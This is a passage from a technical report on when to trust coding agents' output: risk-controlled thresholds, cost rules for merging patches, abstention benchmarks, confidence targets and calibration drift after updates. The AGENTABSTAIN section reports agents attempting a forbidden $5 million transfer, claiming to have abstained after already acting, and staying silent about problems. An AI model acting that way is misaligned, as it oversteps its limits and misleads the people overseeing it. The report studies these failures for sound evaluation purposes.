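The following table compares the fewest accepted runs, all successful, that show a risk below 5% with 95% confidence:

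| Procedure | Error allowed per threshold | Accepted runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on one set, test once on another | 5% | 59 in the second set |
| Fixed order, stop at the first that doesn't pass | 5% | 59 at the first threshold |
| Selection with guaranteed risk, 500 runs | 0.56% | 102 |
| Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | 0.25% | 117 |
| Bonferroni, 125 thresholds | 0.04% | 153 |

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice can matter. They wanted a rule for when to trust a model's answer to a mathematics problem after Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had verified a translation of it. They considered 125 combinations of three cut-offs, using 151 labelled problems and a target risk of 15%. Across 20 random splits of the data, the Bonferroni correction never certified a combination,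 while choosing a combination on one set and testing it on another certified one in 12 of the splits.

The numbers explain why. Their system accepted about 21% of the problems, or some 32 of the 151. Even if all 32 answers had been right, the Bonferroni bound would have been 22%. A better translator into Lean did more than the change of procedure. The system then accepted about 48% of the problems with 98% accuracy, and even the Bonferroni correction succeeded in 17 of the 20 splits. (The splits reuse the same problems, so they aren't 20 independent trials.)

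### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control*, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, originally made a different promise. It limits the average of a loss that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk doesn't qualify, because it can rise, but generalised risk does. Dropping a run can never increase the number of accepted failures. If *f* of *n* labelled tasks are accepted failures at some threshold, the rule is to use the loosest threshold at which

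(*f* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*.

With 100 labelled tasks and a target of 10%, the engineer may choose a threshold that accepts up to nine broken patches. The probability that the next task's patch is both accepted and broken is then at most 10%, averaged over the possible sets of labelled tasks. However, those nine could be among only 15 accepted patches, a selective risk of 60%. She would need to be sure that she wants to limit broken merges per task received rather than per patch merged.

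Kotte uses the name for a procedure that does limit selective risk, with the fixed order of tests described above and 90% confidence. Two of his three bounds are standard formulas that also work for partial credit, such as finding most of the names in a document. For plain success labels, they can require far more runs than necessary. The simplest of them, Hoeffding's inequality as Kotte applies it, would need 738 accepted runs without a failure to show a risk below 5% with 95% confidence, while the exact formula needs 59.

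### What the guarantees assume

All these methods require that future tasks resemble the labelled ones. Conformal risk control assumes that the tasks are *exchangeable*, which means that no statistical test could reliably distinguish the old tasks from the new ones if they were shuffled together. The binomial bounds assume slightly more, that all tasks are independent draws from the same source. Both assumptions fail if the engineer calibrates on easy bugs and then gives the agent difficult ones, or if her supplier updates the agent.

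The guarantee also bounds only the failure rate measured by the labels, which can be wrong. If 29.2% of the accepted passes were false, as in Yao and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Pro, a certified risk of 5% would mean a true risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.708, or 33%. At the 7.6% they report for SWE-bench Verified, the true risk would be 12%. No statistical correction can detect these false passes from the labels alone.

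A certified threshold may still allow a high failure rate on some kinds of task, because the bound covers only the average over all accepted tasks. If 90% of the merged patches correct invoice text and 2% of those fail, while the other 10% change tax rules and 32% of those fail, the overall risk is 5%. An engineer who worries about tax rules has to certify those patches separately, using at least 59 accepted tax-rule runs. The bound also doesn't include mistakes made by whoever handles the declined tasks.

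Finally, the 95% confidence applies to the procedure. If many engineers each followed it with their own sample of labelled tasks, up to one in twenty would choose a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target, and their data would not show it.

### Where certification fails

Kotte tested when such a guarantee is possible for language models that extract names or data from text, answer questions or classify them. He combined six open models, eight data sets, six kinds of confidence and several target risks into 716 configurations. None involved an agent, but agents face the same obstacles. With target risks of up to 20%, the three bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 configurations, or 7% to 11% of the total.

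In the main analysis, no certified threshold exceeded its target risk on the test data. Over five random splits, only one of the 409 thresholds certified with the best of the three bounds exceeded its target. However, it was difficult to certify a threshold at all.

The main reason was that the models failed more often than the target allowed. When extracting data into a fixed format, they failed only 3% of the time, and Kotte could certify the task without declining anything. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, they failed 80% of the time. Any method would have to decline at least 78% of those questions to meet a target of 10%, and Kotte's procedure certified nothing even at a target of 20%. A certificate is still possible when the failure rate is high, because a method can decline most tasks, but the confidence scores must be good enough to identify the few successes.

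Confidence based on token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62 on every data set except the data extraction one, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between repeated answers did better, reaching 0.82 on factual questions. Combining several kinds of confidence raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average, and every configuration certified that way could also be certified with a single kind. Some configurations may have failed certification because Kotte's bounds are looser than the exact formula for tasks with plain right or wrong answers. Tighter bounds wouldn't change the minimum share of tasks to decline.

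Raising the permitted risk to 40% helped Kotte's best bound certify more configurations: 28% of those for extracting names, 13% for answering questions and 19% for classification. A 40% failure rate among accepted outputs may be tolerable for sorting work into piles, but the engineer, who loses ten hours to each broken merge, couldn't accept it.

The worst results came from moving a threshold to new data. Kotte calibrated thresholds for a target risk of 10% on one data set, then applied them to another of the same kind, such as a different collection of factual questions. The risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. The models failed at least 40% of the time on every new data set, and in the two cases that met the target, they declined almost everything.

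## Choosing the threshold and who applies it

A bound on selective risk limits how often the patches the engineer merges unread may fail, but she still has to decide what failure rate to accept. That depends on how much she gains from a working patch, how much she loses from a broken one, and how much she loses by handing the task to someone else.

### The cost rule

Let *b* be the gain from accepting a success, *c* the loss from accepting a failure and *h* the cost of handing over. If a patch works with probability *p*, accepting it is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and handing it over is worth −*h*. She should accept when

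*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*h*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* − *h*)/(*b* + *c*).

Chow's rule for the invoicing software is the special case with *b* = 0, *c* = 10 and *h* = 1, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.9.

Now suppose the engineer also looks after a small reporting tool, where a working patch gains her one hour, a broken one loses her three, and handing over costs nothing. With *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *h* = 0, the threshold is 3/4 = 0.75. If the ten invented runs were patches for this tool, she would get the following results:

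| Patches accepted | Working | Broken | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top two | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Top four | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All seven with confidence of 0.75 or more | 4 | 3 | −5 |
| All ten | 4 | 6 | −14 |

Applying the 0.75 threshold to the raw confidences leaves her five hours worse off than if she had accepted nothing. If the seven confidences had been accurate, the expected gain would have been 3.9 hours. The rule failed because it requires true probabilities and she gave it inflated ones. After the Platt correction fitted earlier, only runs 1 and 2 are above 0.75, at 0.96 and 0.87, so the same rule accepts just those two and gains two hours.

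She fitted the correction to the same ten labels, so that +2 is not evidence that the cut-off works. Even if accepted patches only just broke even, with a 75% chance of working, two out of two would succeed 56% of the time. She needs to keep the cut-off unchanged and test it on new tasks. If eleven patches are accepted there and all of them work, she can be 95% confident that accepted patches at least break even.

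The threshold applies to each patch, not to the average of the batch. An engineer who took 0.75 to mean that a selective risk of 25% is acceptable would accept the top four patches and gain nothing, because the losses on the weaker patches would cancel the gains on the stronger ones.

Setting *h* to zero is right only if a task handed over is worth no more than one nobody attempted. If a colleague then fixes the bug, the firm still gains *b* but uses *r* of his time, so handing over is worth *b* − *r*. That makes *h* = *r* − *b*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *r*/(*b* + *c*). If the fix takes him half an hour, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. She should be more certain before she accepts the agent's work when the alternative is better or takes less time.

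### Checking before deciding

The engineer can often run another check first, such as a second review or extra tests. Suppose a check costs *k* and always reveals whether the patch works, and she then merges the patch if it works and hands it over if it doesn't. Checking is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* − *k*. This is better than handing over immediately when *p* > *k*/(*b* + *h*), and better than accepting immediately when *p* < 1 − *k*/(*c* − *h*).

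For the reporting tool, with a check that costs 0.2 hours, she should hand over patches below 0.20, check those between 0.20 and 0.93, and accept those above 0.93. On the corrected confidences of the ten runs, she accepts run 1, checks runs 2 to 6 and hands over the last four. She ends up with four working patches and spends one hour on checks, a net gain of three hours. (The caution about reusing the ten labels applies here too.)

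Real checks make mistakes. If the check catches only 70% of broken patches and wrongly rejects 10% of working ones, the range in which it is worth running shrinks to between 0.61 and 0.86. Below that range, too many broken patches would pass the check, and above it, the check would help too little to justify running it. An engineer who wants to use an agent's bug-finding review as the check therefore has to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake.

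### A fixed amount of reading time

Suppose a team can review 60 patches a week, however many arrive. If it must merge everything it doesn't read, the best policy is to read the 60 patches with the lowest confidence. The confidence scores only need to rank the patches well, and the threshold is set by how many patches the team has time to read. But the risk then depends on the workload. With 100 patches a week, the team merges 40% of them unread, and with 200 it merges 70% unread. On the risk-coverage curve of the ten runs, this increase raises selective risk from 25% to 43%, even though the agent and the reviewers are no worse than before.

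The best policy is different if the team may also discard patches unread. Reading a patch that it would otherwise have merged saves (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and reading one that it would have discarded gains *pb* on average. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, reading is worth 0.15 at a confidence of 0.95, 0.75 at 0.75, and 0.10 at 0.10. The team should therefore spend its time on patches near the threshold rather than on those that are almost certainly broken. It needs calibrated confidences to identify the patches near the threshold.

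### Irreversible actions

The cost rule uses one loss for every failure, so it works poorly when some failures are far worse than others. Suppose 1% of patches change stored invoices, and a broken one destroys records and loses 1,000 hours of work, while any other broken patch loses three hours. If both kinds of patch fail equally often, the average loss per failure is about 13 hours and the threshold is 0.93. That is too strict for the ordinary patches, which need only 0.75, and much too lax for the invoice patches, which need 0.999.

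A threshold of 0.999 for the dangerous patches is also impractical, because it would take about 3,000 accepted runs without a failure to show that their failure rate is below 0.1%. Reducing the loss is usually easier. If a backup cuts it from 1,000 hours to five, the threshold falls to 0.83. Where no backup is possible, a person should approve the action whatever the agent's confidence.

A gate for irreversible actions also has to come before the command executes, because by the end of the run the agent may already have deleted records.

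### A gate or the agent's own judgement

In all these cases the engineer applies the threshold, using a rule outside the agent. She could instead tell the agent to submit a patch only when it is sure enough, and let it decline the rest of the tasks. This could save computing time on hopeless runs, and the agent may detect problems that a single number doesn't capture.

An external gate is much easier to test than an agent that decides for itself when to abstain. With a gate, an evaluator can calculate coverage and selective risk at every threshold from one set of stored runs with confidences. When the agent decides, a set of runs gives her only one value for each, and she must run the tasks again to see the effect of a different instruction. If the agent accepts a task and then fails it, she also can't tell whether it overestimated its chances or was too willing to take the risk.

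In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) separated these two causes by asking models for both an estimate and a decision. They started with estimates alone, having models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predict their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench before attempting it. All were overconfident, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked the tasks better, but the other two families did not show this pattern.

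Barkan and colleagues then offered the models nine work contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing, so the cost rule puts the threshold at 0.5. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts. Half of the tasks in the 512 sequences were solvable, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract.

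Experience helped some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. Profits also rose considerably for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so general ability did not reliably predict how well a model performed.

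The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since their ability to rank the contracts rose only slightly. Caution raised their profits because they already ranked contracts better than chance, so the ones they now declined were more often the unsolvable ones. Declining contracts at random would not have raised profits. The models' stated estimates fell somewhat but remained too high on average, even after repeated failures.

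Barkan and colleagues found that a cut-off on each model's own estimated likelihood of success predicted nearly all of its decisions. The models were risk-averse, with cut-offs above 0.5, so a modest fall in their estimates led them to decline many more contracts. Their decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates, and errors in those estimates cost them money. However, each reply had to state the likelihood immediately before the decision, which encourages a model to make the two agree.

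The experiment was also easier than real work in some ways. A task counted as solvable if all the original models had solved it and as unsolvable if they had all failed it, so there were few borderline cases. The models were instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so the improvement reflects coaching as well as experience. But they had to answer without hidden reasoning, which may have made their estimates worse.

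### Deciding whether to carry on

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. An agent that learned from its progress could abandon a failing run early.

Most of the models' estimates improved little as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the estimate after submission ranked the tasks significantly better than the estimate after the first call. The Sonnet models' ranking improved at first because their confidence rose quickly in runs that went on to succeed. Their ranking then became worse than it was at the start, as their confidence also rose gradually in the failing runs. Models with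 reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

This is the opposite of the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. Their estimates came from a separate agent, whereas here the agent doing the work judged itself. That could explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed. An agent that becomes more confident as it fails is a particularly poor sole judge of when to stop.

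### When the task itself is the problem

A low chance of success is only one reason to hand a task back. Suppose a customer asks the invoicing agent to delete duplicate invoices without saying which copy to keep. The agent may be almost certain to carry out the deletion correctly, but it should first ask which copy the customer wants. A more capable agent would need to hand over fewer hard bugs, but it would still need to ask this question. Who should receive the task also depends on the reason for handing it back. A hard bug should go to an engineer, an incomplete request to the customer, and a dangerous request to somebody with the authority to approve it.

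*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this second kind of abstention with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as travel booking and file management. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, but the agent should do one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

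The team ran 17 models on tasks from eight categories of situation. The last column gives the share of pairs that the models handled correctly, averaged over the models.

| Reason not to act | When the agent can notice it | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing from the request | Before acting | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | Before acting | 39% |
| The instructions conflict | Before acting | 33% |
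| The stakes are high | Before acting | 36% |
| The tools can't do the job | Before acting | 67% |
| A tool fails | During the work | 56% |
| The evidence conflicts | During the work | 28% |
| A risk comes to light | During the work | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and abstained correctly on 65.4% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 acted correctly on 76.5% and abstained correctly on 79.0%, and was the only model that abstained more reliably than it acted. Across all models, the averages were 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for abstaining.

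Acting well and abstaining well had a weak negative correlation (−0.25), calculated over 136 combinations of model and category rather than over 17 models. Part of it may reflect that some categories, such as conflicting instructions, are easy to act on and hard to refuse. When Liu and colleagues looked at individual pairs within each model, the average correlation was only −0.10. These results don't establish that better agents abstain worse, but they give no reason to expect an agent that completes more tasks to abstain better.

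The models were hardly more cautious when a task would change something. They refused in 63% of responses to tasks that altered the environment and 62% of responses to tasks that only asked for information. Three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused, and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low. An engineer therefore can't assume an agent will raise its own threshold for irreversible actions.

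An agent may refuse too late. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it reported that it had done so, but it had already taken the action or delivered what it should have withheld. Several models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another 17.8%, the agent took no harmful action but didn't report the problem, so a user would not have known that anything needed attention.

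These rates depend on the tasks, which a language model generated. Each model attempted each task only once, and another model judged the written responses. Human reviewers considered 94% to 98% of the sampled pairs well designed, so faulty tasks are unlikely to account for most of the failures.

Some of these situations suit a gate that does not depend on the agent's confidence. Liu and colleagues describe a checkpoint, proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, that blocks a tool call when information, verification or authority is missing. The checkpoint then requests clarification, runs a limited check or hands the task to a person.

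### Telling the model how sure to be

A user who wants an agent to apply the threshold itself has to tell it the threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they listed, including SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

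Their remedy is to add an instruction to each question that states a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. This is the cost rule with *b* = 1, *h* = 0 and a loss chosen to put the threshold at *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the loss is 3, as for the reporting tool. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which would put the threshold at 0.67.) For *t* = 0.9 the loss is 9.

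Kalai and colleagues want the target in the instructions because the right level of caution is unclear when the penalty is unstated. With a stated target, a single model could do best at every level of caution. They also want the target in established benchmarks, since developers have little reason to train for a separate honesty test if guessing still raises scores on the tests used for rankings. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

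One weakness of the instruction is that it does not correct the model's estimates. An agent that produced the ten invented runs under a target of 0.75 and followed the instruction exactly, using its own confidences, would have submitted seven patches and scored −5.

Grading errors are another difficulty for coding benchmarks, because penalties magnify their effect. If faulty tests reject 10% of correct patches, an agent that is certain of its patch has only a 90% chance of passing. With a target of 0.9, its expected score for submitting is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so on average it gains nothing by submitting a correct patch. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so a strict target there would be nearly meaningless until someone repairs them.

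The choice of target is also somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept this, because the harm a mistake does depends on the application, and they argue that a stated target is at least fair. That seems reasonable for a public benchmark, but a firm should still derive its target from its own losses.

### Training a model to follow the target

Early attempts to train models this way failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues varied the target during training and found that the model's error rate hardly changed. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that one model has too little capacity to handle every level of caution.

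He and colleagues trace the failure to the training method, which scores each answer in a group of answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, each wrong answer scores −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the larger penalty increases the standard deviation and the distance from the average by the same factor. The size of the penalty, which is the only difference between one target and another, affects the scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

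They solve this by dropping the division. Each wrong answer in the example then scores −1.5 with the smaller penalty and −7.5 with the larger one. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets could dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards for a question by a factor that shrinks as the target rises, and they phase this in. The factor scales gains and losses equally, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

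They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with Wu and colleagues' method behaved almost the same at every target.

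This is good evidence that one model can learn to adjust its caution on request. But at a target of 0.9, the model was wrong on about 19% of the questions it answered, nearly twice the 10% the target allows. He and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it needs no calibration after training. However, a user who needs 90% accuracy would still have to measure the accuracy each target delivers, and might find that no target is strict enough. The study did not test agents.

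### Does confidence drive the decision?

Stated targets can work only if a model's confidence influences whether it abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first made a model choose one of four options and recorded its confidence in its answers, then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

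GPT-4o's original confidence predicted which questions it would decline far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. But it didn't abstain very skilfully. It declined 57% of the questions and got 69% of the others right, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the team altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, while it processed a question. They measured the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the team defined high confidence as a large gap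 between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so the change may also have directly affected the model's tendency to abstain.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, but the models followed them only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained until the team reworded the instruction. The team measured confidence from token probabilities and corrected it, so part of the mismatch may arise because a model uses a different estimate of its own confidence.

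These results make Kalai and colleagues' proposal more plausible, since the models already have an internal quantity that a target could act on. Barkan and colleagues' results with contracts also support it, on tasks closer to an agent's work. Both studies also suggest that a model will decide badly whenever its confidence is wrong, even if it follows the instruction faithfully. Kumaran and colleagues searched Gemma's internal activity for information about whether its answer was correct, beyond the confidence they could already measure, and found almost none that influenced its abstentions. If the same is true of coding agents, letting an agent decide whether to abstain gives the engineer no better information than asking for its confidence and applying her own threshold.

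### Combining the two

The invoicing engineer should therefore make the merge decision outside the agent, by comparing corrected confidences with a threshold derived from her losses. She should still tell the agent to stop and ask when a request is incomplete or contradictory, because its confidence in the patch may not reflect those problems. For commands that destroy records or move money, the software around the agent should require a person's approval, since the agent may act first and object afterwards.

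She also has to measure the agent and the gate together. If the agent declines 20 of 100 tasks and the gate accepts 40 of the other 80, her coverage is 0.4; reporting 0.5 would leave out the 20 tasks the agent declined. The agent may decline the tasks on which it would have been least confident, so confidence can relate to success differently in the remaining runs. She should fit the correction and choose the threshold on runs with the same abstention instructions she will use in practice, and repeat both steps if she changes those instructions.

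## How confidence and success drift apart in deployed coding agents

The engineer fitted her correction and threshold to the agent as it was when she collected her labelled runs. *Drift* is a change over time in the relation between confidence and observed success. After enough drift, the threshold no longer meets her target.

An agent's success rate can fall without its confidence becoming less accurate. Suppose a coding agent has been succeeding on 60% of its tasks, with a mean corrected confidence of 0.60. If success falls to 45% and mean confidence falls to 0.45, the agent is less useful, but its average confidence still matches its success rate. If mean confidence stays at 0.60 instead, a reviewer who relies on that confidence will merge patches she should have read. Calibration can also fail while the agent works as well as ever, for instance if success stays at 60% and mean confidence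 rises to 0.75.

| What changes | Expected success | Observed success | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model or the software around it | Can rise, fall or stay the same | Follows the agent's ability | Can change even if observed success doesn't |
| The mix of tasks | Changes only as far as the agent recognises hard tasks | Falls with harder tasks, rises with easier ones | Can change over all tasks but stay the same within each kind |
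| The standard of success | Stays the same | Falls if the standard gets stricter | Can change, because different patches count as failures |
| How the engineer requests or stores confidence | Can jump | Stays the same | Survives a uniform shift, but a new prompt can reorder runs |
| Users hand over harder work | Often stays high | Falls | Can weaken if the agent is confident on hard tasks it fails |

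### Changes to the model or its software

A supplier can change an agent without changing its name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model thought for less time. It reversed this on 7 April.
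- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again on every later turn, and the agent lost track of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the agent to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

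The three changes did not affect Anthropic's direct interface to the models, so a test of the model alone would have missed them. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the reported problems at first, and weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the April instruction. The complaints looked inconsistent because each change affected different users on different dates. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The 3% drop sounds far milder, but it measures only one of the three changes, and satisfied users rarely complain.

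Something similar had happened the year before, when three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse at times between August and early September, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user may notice a bad step even if the agent later repairs it and passes the test.

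Both accounts document changes in the quality of the agent's work but omit its confidence before and after, so nobody outside the company can tell whether confidence fell with quality.

Software updates can also change confidence directly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines successive releases of one agent's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. One release increased token use by 139% and another by 182%, and both passed all the automated checks. More than 300 tests checked whether the software ran correctly, but none measured how well the agent did coding tasks. A predictor that uses step length as an input, like the one with 48 features, could give different confidences after such a release even if the patches were just as good.

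Replacing the model can change how well confidence ranks successes above failures without changing the success rate. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a replacement can lose old successes while gaining new ones. Suppose the old agent solved 60 of 100 bugs, and the engineer's threshold accepted 40 patches, two of them broken. The new agent also solves 60, but it fails ten bugs that the old one solved and solves ten that the old one failed. Suppose also that its confidence on each bug is the same as before, so the threshold accepts patches for the same 40 bugs. If six of the newly failed bugs are among those 40, and the two patches that were already broken still are, eight accepted patches are now broken. Selective risk has risen from 5% to 20%, while expected and observed success are unchanged.

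When a coding agent is updated with a new model, the model doesn't necessarily cause every change in results. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Liu and Han of seven models in three coding harnesses. On hard tasks, a median of 13% of results flipped between pass and fail when the same agent ran again. The median was also 13% when the harness changed. Measuring the effect of an update therefore requires repeated runs of the old agent as well as runs of the new one.

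### Different tasks, and harder ones

A change in the mix of tasks can lower observed success even if the agent stays the same. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems, such as slow code. Developers accepted 87% of Codex's fixes in library projects but only 56% in projects the paper classes as "Language". If half of a firm's fixes moved from the first category to the second, the acceptance rate would fall by about 15 points. A single project can also distort a category's acceptance rate. FrostWire merged 15 of its 16 fixes from Copilot, while other projects in the same category merged 65% of theirs.

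If the agent's confidence falls as much as its success rate on the harder kind of task, the threshold still works. If confidence falls by less, the agent becomes more overconfident. When the engineer knows how the mix of tasks has changed, she can weight each old run by the new share of its kind of task divided by the old share. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends similar weighting for mild shifts in the tasks, and new calibration runs after an update to the agent. Weighting can't help with a kind of task missing from the old runs.

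Agents also change their own future tasks, because each merged patch becomes part of the code that later patches must work with. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which agents built on their own earlier code through 98 milestones, and the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%. The accumulated code may not explain the whole fall, because later milestones may have been inherently harder.

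Users can also make the tasks harder. The engineer might start by assigning corrections to invoice text and, after nearly all of them work, hand over changes to the tax rules. The agent's success rate then falls because she assigned harder tasks, but its confidence may barely drop. In Princeton University's airline tasks, average confidence hardly differed between a weak agent and a strong one. The agent's early success may also lead her to read fewer patches just as she starts handing over harder bugs, which makes the problem worse.

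There is little direct evidence of how often confidence and success drift apart in deployed coding agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes three of Codex's pull requests in a project called Kiln. An early one changed a test configuration, and the developers merged it within about a day. Later, a broad change took two weeks to merge, and the developers closed another after five weeks because it was still incomplete. The pattern is consistent with increasingly ambitious tasks, but the study doesn't attribute it to trust, and three pull requests are only anecdotal evidence.

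### When only the base rate changes

In one special case, the engineer can correct every confidence using just the old and new success rates. Let *π* be the base rate and *c* a confidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success at that confidence are

P(*Y* = 1 | *c*) / P(*Y* = 0 | *c*) = [P(*c* | *Y* = 1) / P(*c* | *Y* = 0)] × *π*/(1 − *π*).

The term in square brackets compares how often this confidence occurs among successful runs with how often it occurs among failed ones. If those two patterns stay the same, only the last term changes. She can therefore multiply the old odds by

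*r* = [*π*_new/(1 − *π*_new)] / [*π*_old/(1 − *π*_old)].

Suppose observed success rises from 35% to 50%. The base-rate odds rise from 0.35/0.65 = 0.538 to 1, so the ratio of new to old odds, *r*, is 1.857. A calibrated confidence of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying by *r* gives new odds of 2.79, which is a confidence of 2.79/3.79, or about 0.74. Her threshold of 0.90 now corresponds to an old confidence of 0.83, so she can accept more patches.

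AUROC depends only on the patterns of confidence within successes and within failures, so it stays the same when only the base rate of success changes, but selective risk changes. In the ten invented runs, a threshold of 0.90 accepts three of the four successes and one of the six failures, for a selective risk of 25%. If the base rate fell from 0.40 to 0.20 and those proportions held, the threshold would accept successes on 0.2 × 3/4 = 15% of all tasks and failures on 0.8 × 1/6 = 13%, and selective risk would rise to 47%.

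Mean confidence would fall only from 0.80 to 0.76, because the agent's mean confidence on failures, 0.72, isn't much lower than its 0.92 on successes. The better an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, the more its mean confidence responds to a change in the success rate. An engineer who watched only this agent's mean confidence could easily miss the drop in its success rate.

The odds correction does harm when its assumption is false. The hypothetical agent completes 90% of text corrections and 20% of tax changes, and reports matching confidences of 0.9 and 0.2. If text corrections rise from half of its tasks to three-quarters, observed success rises from 55% to 72.5%. Its confidences are still exactly right, but the odds correction would change them to 0.95 and 0.35, making a calibrated agent overconfident.

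Mean confidence can help identify which case applies. Here it rises by 17.5 points, as much as observed success, whereas a change in the base rate alone would have raised it by only about 9. A more reliable check is to compare the confidence distribution of recent successes with that of old successes, and do the same for failures. These distributions are also likely to change after a model update, or when a faulty new test starts rejecting good patches, because high-confidence patches are then counted as failures.

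### Moving a predictor to another agent

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* tested whether an engineer who switches agents can keep her existing predictor of success. It used 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The predictor was trained on runs from nine models and tested on runs from the tenth. It predicted the outcome of a run from the actions and results so far, once it estimated at least a 95% chance of success or of failure.

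Averaged over all ten models, its confidence was close to its accuracy when it called a success (96.6% confident, 94.6% correct), but well above it when it called a failure (96.1% confident, 85.4% correct). The audit then applied the odds correction, using each new model's true success rate. This reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.6 points to 4.2 for failure calls, but only from 1.9 to 1.7 for success calls.

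Errors for some models were larger than the averages suggest. Only 78% of the predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were right, which made them 19 points too confident, or 14 after correcting for the base rate. Someone who accepted its runs at 95% confidence would have expected about one failure in twenty but got more than one in five. Predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were also about 11 points too confident, both before and after the correction.

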